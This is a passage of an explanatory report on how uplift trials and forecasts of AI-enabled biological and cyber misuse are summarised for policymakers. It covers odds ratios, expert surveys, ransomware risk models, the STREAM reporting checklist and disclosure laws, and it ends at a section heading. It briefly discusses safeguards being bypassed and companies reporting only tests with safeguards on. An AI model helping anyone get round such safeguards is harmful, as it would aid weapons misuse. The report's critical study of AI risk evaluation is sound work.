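Some of the more candid summaries also made people less interested in wearing glasses. Losing interest in a treatment is a sensible response to doubt about its benefit. With AI misuse, the doubt is about a danger, and an official who responded the same way would take fewer precautions. A report on an uncertain risk should therefore make clear that the risk could be larger than the best estimate as well as smaller.

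The laboratory trial's abstract would probably cause several of these problems. It helpfully gives both completion rates, but the only measure of uncertainty beside them is "P = 0.759". This means that if models had no effect, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about 76 percent of the time. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a 76 percent chance that models don't work. The abstract gives an interval for the pooled estimate of 1.4 but not for the main outcome, and it doesn't mention that low completion rates made the trial insensitive.

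The abstract states near its end that models "did not substantially increase" completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". A reader can quote the first half as reassurance or the second as a warning, but neither half conveys that the team was unsure.

A version based on Holst and colleagues' findings might read: "Of 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 people with only the internet. So few people finished that we are not sure whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference. An increase of more than about 7 people in every 100 is unlikely, but a smaller increase could still double the completion rate. People with models did get further on most individual steps."

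This version explains the upper end of the interval in words and leaves out the lower end because it would confuse readers. The published interval for the difference starts at −9.9 percentage points, and a reader who has just learned that about 7 in 100 people finished without AI would wonder how models could reduce that by 10. This is possible because the true rate without AI is also uncertain and could be higher. A technical reader would still need the full interval, which could go in a table below the text.

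Holst and colleagues' trials suggest that even a careful version would confuse many people, since most participants who saw the margin of error misread it. Those participants were members of the public reading about a mild health precaution. Officials may be more used to statistics, but they would be reading about a much more frightening subject.

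## Forecasts that turn uplift into a yearly probability of catastrophe

An official setting a budget for safeguards needs to know how likely a real disaster is, but no uplift trial measures this. Researchers have tried to estimate it by asking experts how a given AI result would change the yearly risk, and by building models that multiply the number of possible attackers by their chances of success.

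### From 3 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000

The best-known survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). Seventy-eight percent of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

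Participants first estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent at first, and 1.5 percent for the scenario in which AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

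The table states this change in several ways. The ten-year figures assume that the risk stays the same each year.

| Measure | First forecast | If AI reaches the milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times as high, or 1.2 percentage points more |
| Natural frequency | 3 in 1,000 years | 15 in 1,000 years | 12 more in 1,000 years |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 3.0% | 14.0% | 11 percentage points more |
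| Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 more |

Expected deaths are the probability of an epidemic multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. The figures in the last row are minimums because the question covered only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. They are also averages that no actual year would resemble, since nearly every year would have no such deaths and a rare year would have a great many.

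Perrigo (2025) opened a piece in TIME's *In the Loop* by writing that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". But the experts had compared two scenarios for 2028, not two successive years.

The experts gave the 0.3 percent forecast before the institute asked them to assume anything, so it already includes whatever chance they gave to AI reaching the milestone and is not the risk in a world without AI. Suppose one forecaster gave both median answers, 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI reaches the milestone, and thought the milestone had a 10 percent chance. That person's forecast without the milestone would have to be about 0.17 percent, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.3. The milestone would then multiply the risk by about nine, rather than by the five that comes from dividing 1.5 by 0.3.

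The experts were also badly wrong about timing. Most did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. An expert who learned that AI could pass the test so early might decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought, so the result does not establish that the risk had risen to 1.5 percent.

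The surveyed experts also expected safeguards to lower the risk, but in a different scenario. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept the most advanced models proprietary and protected them against attempts to get around their safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 1.5 and 0.4 percent figures but not the 1.25, so a reader could easily think the safeguards cut the risk from 1.5 percent.

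The institute described 0.4 percent as close to the baseline of 0.3 percent. The difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but that is a relative increase of one third.

### How forecasters reacted to the laboratory trial

Later in 2025, the institute surveyed another panel about the trial that Hong and colleagues ran for Active Site. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the core laboratory tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions.

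| Group | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists' predictions imply the lower ratio, which was closer to the actual one. The virologists greatly overestimated how easily novices could do the work, but they expected AI to make relatively little difference. The groups were small, so neither ranking is certain.

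The panel also forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The definition included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was again 0.3 percent, even though this definition was broader and o3 had passed the virology milestone months earlier. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were different people, but the result is another reason not to treat 1.5 percent as the current risk.

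Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, or 0.1 percentage points. A modest change was sensible because the trial's result was so uncertain. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

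Parry and colleagues then asked for forecasts under more worrying results. The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without. This fivefold uplift in the laboratory raised the forecast risk to only about 2.3 times its earlier level. The median rose to 1.3 percent if half the participants succeeded.

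Oddly, the first panel raised its forecast fivefold for success on a written test, while the second panel made a smaller change for success at laboratory work. The second panel may have already allowed for what AI could do on written tests. Its members did not expect such a trial result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

### From people with the skill to people who attack

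A model can show why risk rises less than skill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the chance that one person or a very small group would deliberately start an epidemic. Righetti, who also worked on the laboratory trial, multiplied six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

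The AI scenario in this model expresses uplift as a difference in success rates rather than a ratio. It assumes that a randomized trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimated that the number of people capable of an attack would then rise 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15 to about 1.0 percent. The chance of an epidemic rises less than the number of capable people because trained biologists, who could already do more of the work, were also the group Righetti thought most likely to attempt an attack.

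Righetti estimated that expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. The central figures are medians from a simulation, which give little weight to the worst outcomes. Multiplying Righetti's yearly chances by the central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 3,750 and 26,000 expected deaths, nearly twice the medians. A budget should use the average rather than the median because the worst outcomes account for much of the expected harm.

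Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These results are broadly in line with Righetti's by the standards of this subject, but the difference could still change a decision. Righetti valued the 12,000 extra deaths in the original estimate at about $100 billion, the level that OpenAI's safety framework treats as severe harm. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths would come to only about $50 billion.

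### A ransomware model in six steps

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI proposed a more general method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies those steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the example here, criminal groups steal and encrypt the data of small businesses and then demand a ransom.

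The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team considered categories that allow 560 combinations and picked nine that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.

Next, the team splits each scenario into parameters that somebody can estimate. For ransomware, these are the number of groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The team calculates the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at several stages, much like the five-step project in the first section. Here, though, experts estimate the chance of each stage assuming the previous one succeeded, so the stages don't have to be independent.

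In the third step, the team estimates the baseline, meaning the yearly damage if AI gives attackers no real help:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

This means 128 successful attacks a year. Real data support parts of the estimate but often conflict. One security company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000, and another at $2.73 million. To catch mistakes, the team calculated that if all such criminals earned about as much as those in the model, worldwide ransom payments would total $600 million, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million. It also secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three.

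The fourth step is to choose indicators of what AI can do. Murray and colleagues consider uplift studies and attempts by experts to provoke harmful behavior the most comprehensive evidence, but too expensive and too quick to go out of date. They used two automated tests instead, each with 40 hacking tasks. The "uplift" in this model is therefore estimated from test scores rather than measured in people.

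Mapping, the fifth step, connects the test scores to the parameters. Nine cybersecurity experts answered questions such as how many groups would attack if AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for a parameter and gave a figure three times lower.

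Finally, a computer combines the estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each parameter from that expert's range, and calculating the yearly damage. The thousands of results form a distribution that shows both a central figure and the chance of much greater damage.

Experts were too scarce to do this for all nine scenarios, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' most likely figure was $103 million a year, with a 90 percent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For AI that could solve every task in the tests, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

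The $103 million figure and the $102 million baseline are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't mean that the AI of late 2025 added nothing. The baseline is a product of best estimates, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the most damaging outcomes.

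The model also assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, and it leaves out improvements in defenses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They think the results are more useful for comparing risks and pinpointing where experts disagree.

### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate catastrophic risks (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The models search for evidence themselves. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts include biological and cyber risks and update every week. The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on questions that have known answers.

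Close agreement between language models could make their forecasts look more certain than they are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90 percent of model estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90 percent of their estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The models may agree because they share training data and methods, not because their forecasts are better informed. In the ransomware model, simulated experts also varied less than human experts, who predicted much larger increases in total risk.

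The choice of average also matters a lot. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, but their mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. The outbreak forecasts show the same effect on a smaller scale. A quarter of that panel gave 1 percent or more, so the panel's mean must have been at least about 0.33 percent.

Dashboards also make it easy to confuse forecasts that cover different periods. The institute cites an expert estimate of a 0.3 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. The median in both epidemic surveys is also 0.3 percent, but that figure covers a single year and includes epidemics that don't involve AI.

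### The case for reporting a ratio

The strongest reason to report a ratio is that nobody knows the baseline risk. In the second panel, the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Two forecasters at opposite ends of that range could still agree that a certain model would double the risk. If a forecaster puts every probability ten times too high, the difference is also ten times too high, but the ratio is unaffected.

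The baseline can't be settled from history either. Fifty years without a certain kind of attack would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a yearly risk as high as 5.8 percent, since a risk of that size would leave 50 years free of attacks about one time in twenty. A laboratory trial, by contrast, can estimate a ratio in a few months.

Absolute figures can also make a serious danger look trivial. Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people, and AI raises the yearly chance of one from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, but an official who reads that the risk rose by 0.01 percentage points may stop reading. The official is more likely to look further after reading that the risk doubled.

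### Showing a range of baselines

An official cannot work out how much a safeguard is worth from a ratio alone, though. Suppose AI multiplies the risk of an epidemic by five, the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would remove the whole increase. The table uses the second panel's lower-quartile, median and upper-quartile baselines.

| Yearly baseline | With AI | Extra expected deaths a year | Cost per death prevented |
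|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.025% | 20 | $5 million |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 1,200 | about $83,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 4,000 | $25,000 |

The ratio is the same in every row, but the benefit varies 200-fold. The official may still not need to know which row is right, because Righetti's figures imply that preventing a death is worth about $8 million, and at that value the safeguard is worth buying at all three baselines. If it cost $1 billion a year instead, each death prevented would cost $50 million at the lowest baseline, and the decision would depend on which forecaster was right. Officials would then have a good reason to pay for better evidence about the baseline before arguing further about the ratio.

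Forecasters also cannot simply use a trial's ratio as the ratio of risks. The second panel thought that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would go with an outbreak risk only 2.3 times as high.

Ratios also fail for attacks that don't happen now. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant, for which someone would have to estimate the absolute number of attempts.

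A good summary would therefore give the ratio, apply it to a low, a middle and a high baseline, and state the expected harm for each. It should also label the baselines as judgments. The 200-fold range may be the most important thing an official learns from the summary.

### Very small probabilities

Even well-chosen baselines may not mean much to readers, because people are bad at telling tiny probabilities apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told different groups that a chemical plant's yearly chance of causing a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The groups judged the plant about equally risky. People distinguished the risks better when they could compare them with detailed descriptions of more familiar risks.

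Readers also tend to notice the number of victims more than the number of people at risk, a mistake called denominator neglect. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice the first. A report that gives the risk without AI as "3 in 1,000" and the risk with AI as "150 in 10,000" could therefore exaggerate a fivefold increase, while writing the same risks as "30 in 10,000" and "15 in 1,000" could hide it.

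The unit of time can have a similar effect. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that a failure serious enough to prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A passenger can learn little from either figure about how many crashes to expect across a whole fleet, because that also depends on how many aircraft are flying.

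A risk ladder, which lists hazards from least to most likely, provides the familiar comparisons that Kunreuther and colleagues found useful. But Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) found that the same risk seemed more threatening when it appeared higher on the ladder, so a designer could make AI misuse look worse by leaving out the more likely hazards above it. A ladder for officials should also show how many people each hazard could kill, because an accident and a pandemic may be equally likely but differ greatly in their death tolls.

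### "Very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely"

Some reports use words instead of small numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines its terms as fixed probability ranges. "Likely" means at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. "Unlikely" means at most 33 percent, "very unlikely" at most 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent.

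Readers don't reliably use these definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from the panel's reports on members of the public in 24 countries. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. They understood the terms better when each one appeared in the sentence with its numerical range beside it.

The scale would work poorly for AI misuse even if everyone knew it. The median forecast of 0.3 percent counts as "exceptionally unlikely", and so would 0.9 percent, so the risk could triple without changing the term. A fivefold increase, to 1.5 percent, would change the term to "very unlikely", which sounds like a small step. And if readers take every term to mean a probability closer to 50 percent than it does on the scale, they will think that both risks are much higher than the forecasters do.

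Murray and colleagues also point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove, while ten times more damage should show up in the next year's figures. Checking a forecast against one year's figures works for cybercrime, where attacks happen every day. It is much less informative for an epidemic with a yearly risk of 0.3 or 1.5 percent, because a year without one is by far the most likely outcome under either forecast.

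## How uplift findings pass from company reports to governments

Few officials read a system card or a full account of a trial. The rest rely on summaries, press releases and briefings, which have to leave out most of the detail and often give the conclusion without the information a reader would need to judge it.

### A written protocol becomes laboratory work

A December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with using the internet alone. The report gives an interval for this ratio but does not present either group's success rate alongside it.

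The institute tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check its grading, but did not say that participants had carried out their own protocols. Transformer's story left out the interval and said the institute "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab". Many readers would take this to mean that novices had done the laboratory work.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further. It said AI was enabling people without expertise to do laboratory work once "out of reach" for them, but gave no number or comparison. The claim probably comes from a different sentence in the report, which said novices in the institute's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. That sentence gave no success rate for people without a model, so it can't show that the work was out of reach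 before.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a few participants with models completed the core tasks, but about as many participants without models did too. One could truthfully write that novices "can succeed" with AI, but that would leave out the comparison.

The press release included a good caveat, that the findings came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risks. Two shorter official documents left out the uplift figure: UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which said the report would "inform policy decisions".

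### "Substantial assistance"

The numbers disappeared more gradually from accounts of Anthropic's Opus 4 result. The system card reported the ratio of 2.53, the group sizes, the internet comparator and critical failures in every plan. On the day of the release, Perrigo (2025) began another TIME article by reporting that the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than "prior models". That was accurate, but a comparison with earlier models doesn't show how much Opus 4 adds to an internet search.

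A month later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified to a US House committee. In the misuse passage of his written testimony, Clark (2025) said that Anthropic could mitigate the risks through "careful testing and controls", and that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's posed the same risks without the same protections. He gave no test results for either company's models, so the committee could not check the comparison.

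The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes the research for governments, said that AI systems without safeguards "provided substantial assistance in bioweapon acquisition proxy tasks" compared with the internet alone. This sentence keeps the comparison and makes clear that the tasks were stand-ins, but it leaves out the ratio, the margin of error, the group sizes and the critical failures. The report also calls the trial a "real-world uplift study", although participants only wrote plans.

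The chapter then warns that earlier studies, which found little or no effect, had small samples. An official could easily conclude from this that a stronger study had replaced weaker ones, but Anthropic's groups were much smaller than those in OpenAI's 2024 trial. The chapter does say later that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer results.

The summary at the start of that chapter gives no uplift figure. Its only performance figure is that a recent model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The model answered only about 44 percent of the questions correctly, which was enough to beat most experts because the test is very hard. Readers can easily mistake the 94 percent for o3's score.

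AAP's press release for the report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, said that companies had added safeguards after tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. This describes the companies' reasoning correctly, but the same words would fit both a test that found a large effect and one too small to detect any.

| Source | Size of effect | Margin of error | Comparator | What was measured |
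|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 | Internet alone | Writing a feasible protocol |
| Transformer | "Almost five times more likely" | None | Internet alone | Writing a protocol, apparently tested in a laboratory |
| UK government press release | None | None | None | Success at laboratory work |
| Anthropic's system card | 2.53 times the score | "±", not explained | Internet alone | Written plans, all with critical failures |
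| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "Substantial assistance" | None | Internet alone | Proxy tasks |
| AAP press release | None | None | None | Possible help to novices |

Briefings for legislators can be even more general. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, opens by noting that "some researchers argue" AI may be misused to produce dangerous compounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 booklet for policymakers, contains no uplift results. It suggests useful questions for officials to ask anyone proposing a policy, such as what evidence they rely on, what would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive in time. Evidence from uplift trials may not arrive in time, because developers often release newer models before the results come out.

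Any summary of a trial loses some detail. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, argues that a summary is still accountable if readers can trace the steps from the task to the result and from the result to the decision. Samadi's main example is a test of how persuasive OpenAI's GPT-4o was. The model's voice mode scored as low risk and its text only "marginally" crossed into medium risk, but the headline score was "Medium".

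### What the STREAM standard asks for

Better summaries need better originals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 items for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits. The items fall into six groups:

- the threat a test relates to, and the results that would rule a danger in or out
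- the number and type of questions, and how graders marked the answers
- the version of the model, its safeguards during testing, and the methods testers used to get its best performance
- the average score, the margin of error and the number of runs
- the performance of people on the same test, or a reason for not measuring it
- the reasoning from the results to the conclusion, including any disagreements and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

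STREAM rates how fully a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a full description of a poor test would score well. The first version formally covers only benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions without a human participant, but an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items. Anthropic's Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. All three analysts had helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed, so the scores show how far the reports fall short of a new ideal, not whether the companies broke promises.

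No report was best at everything. Google, unlike the other two companies, gave confidence intervals for a virology test, but it left out the human scores that they included. One or more companies at least partly met the standard for 16 of 23 items, so each could improve a good deal by copying the others.

None of the three companies published a sample question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. The missing sample questions are hard to excuse because the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) had already recommended including one, with any hazardous detail removed, and all three companies belong to the forum.

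Omissions like these can change what a result appears to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the others. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

In OpenAI's report, o3 scored 59 percent on a multiple-choice version of the virology test, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. Depending on the version and the comparison, one could report that o3 was no better than o1, that it scored nine points higher, or that it outperformed 94 percent of experts.

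The forum also recommends that reports on studies with human participants describe the participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI model. Such detail is more important for uplift trials than for benchmarks, because readers have less information for interpreting the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the only tests in company reports whose results outsiders could clearly interpret.

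### Missing results and hidden thresholds

Companies sometimes describe tests without publishing the results. Meta did this in its model card for Llama 4, which describes testing whether the model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks. A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have run an uplift trial with novices and marks Meta "None", though some readers have taken Meta's description to refer to such a trial.

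An official can't tell from this whether Meta found no uplift, found some, or never ran a trial. The gap is serious because anyone can download Llama 4 and remove its safeguards, and Meta can't recall the downloaded copies.

Developers also disclose their thresholds unevenly. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and they urge the company to share more of them. Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests but doesn't say how it combines the results into a decision. If one result is above its threshold and three are below, outsiders can't predict what the company will do.

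### Checks by outsiders

An outside review in September 2026 examined Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's higher chemical and biological threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it could let a well-resourced team do without the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not reached it but thought the evidence was thin.

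Most of the case rested on the subjective judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. One automated test may also have underestimated the model, because it gave Mythos 5.1 about $50 of computing while human participants had two to three hours of skilled work. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

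The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not reported any outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outside groups an early version of the model to assess other risks. The reviewers themselves saw only the public evidence. Their agreement with Anthropic's conclusion means that it was plausible given what Anthropic chose to publish, which is much weaker than independent confirmation.

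They pointed to SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of a better arrangement, in which an outside assessor sees the private data behind a decision, asks follow-up questions and then publishes its own conclusions. SecureBio says it publishes its own statement beside the company's report, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections.

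Outside reviewers who see a company's private material may still disagree with its conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerned AI that automates research, a different danger from misuse. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The claim could still be true, but an official who had relied on the company's summary would have been too confident in it.

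Reviews like these depend on the company's goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what outsiders may test, and that they don't have to act on the findings. It proposes requiring independent biological tests of any model the US government buys or uses. SecureBio would probably benefit from this rule because it does such testing, but its description of the problem matches what the Mythos 5.1 reviewers found.

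### What the law requires

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, applies its strictest rules to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

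The law lets companies remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have brought its disclosure rules close to those in California's SB 53, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows for most incidents.

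The EU's system gives officials more information than it gives the public. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, generally by the time they release it. The report includes test results, samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and any available reports from independent evaluators. The public may get only a summary. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the think tank BISI's analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

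None of these rules requires a developer to report the control group's success rate with an uplift ratio, or a confidence interval with a finding of "no significant effect". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear whether a true but incomplete sentence about a small trial would break that rule.

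Anthropic has proposed a stronger federal system. Its June 2026 framework would have developers test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency, according to Legis1, a site that covers US legislation.

### Which details need to stay secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A description of how a model helped someone past a difficult step could help an attacker past the same step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers who run or publish a study of weapons development could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. This is partly why they use harmless substitute tasks. Some relevant data are also classified.

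Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold details, though these are weaker. The methods that get the best performance from a model may be valuable to competitors. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being more capable.

None of this justifies leaving out the figures officials most need. Telling the public that a group had eight people, or that controls scored 25 percent, does not help anyone build a weapon. A high uplift figure could show attackers which model to use, but a company that has published a ratio has already taken that risk, and adding the baseline and the interval does not increase it.

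*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues gave companies credit for items handled this way.

A fuller confidential report would also let officials see material that no company is likely to publish, such as Anthropic's private estimates of success rates for the whole process of making a weapon. But it only helps a government whose staff can interpret it, and nobody outside can correct the staff's mistakes. The UK institute worked largely like this for its first two years, when by its own account it had "primarily shared" its results within government and with AI companies. Legislators not cleared to see such reports would still depend on press releases, so confidential reporting is a poor replacement for a good public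 summary.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company that finds a large uplift may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards, which gives it a reason to find a small one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* compares this with cases from other industries, including one in which Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. It also warns that developers could report only tests run with a model's safeguards on. These tests make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

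A company that wants a reassuring result can get one without falsifying anything. A small trial will probably find "no significant effect" even if the model helps. Requiring companies to publish the confidence interval would remove most of the benefit of keeping the trial small.

Those who report uplift results also have reasons to exaggerate them. A model that could help make a weapon sounds powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Alarming results support calls for regulation, which large companies can usually afford more easily than small ones. Testing organizations, safety nonprofits and government institutes find it easier to raise money when the danger seems serious, and alarming headlines attract more readers.

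It is hard to show that any of these motives caused a particular error, and time pressure and ordinary summarizing explain many of the errors at least as well. The retellings often exaggerated what the original headline suggested. People with no obvious stake in the answer turned OpenAI's "mild uplift" into "no effect", while the UK institute's result about writing protocols became a claim about laboratory work.

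Publishing thresholds before a trial helps against both kinds of bias, because outsiders can then see when a company changes them. Anthropic had published its earlier warning level for critical failures, and without that number readers could not have told that Mythos Preview would have triggered it.

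## Summary tables and fact boxes, applied to an uplift trial

A checklist such as STREAM lists what developers should publish, but an official with five minutes to read needs the main result on one page. Medicine has two well-known layouts for this. Cochrane puts a summary-of-findings table in its reviews, and the researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box for people choosing a medicine.

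### The summary-of-findings table

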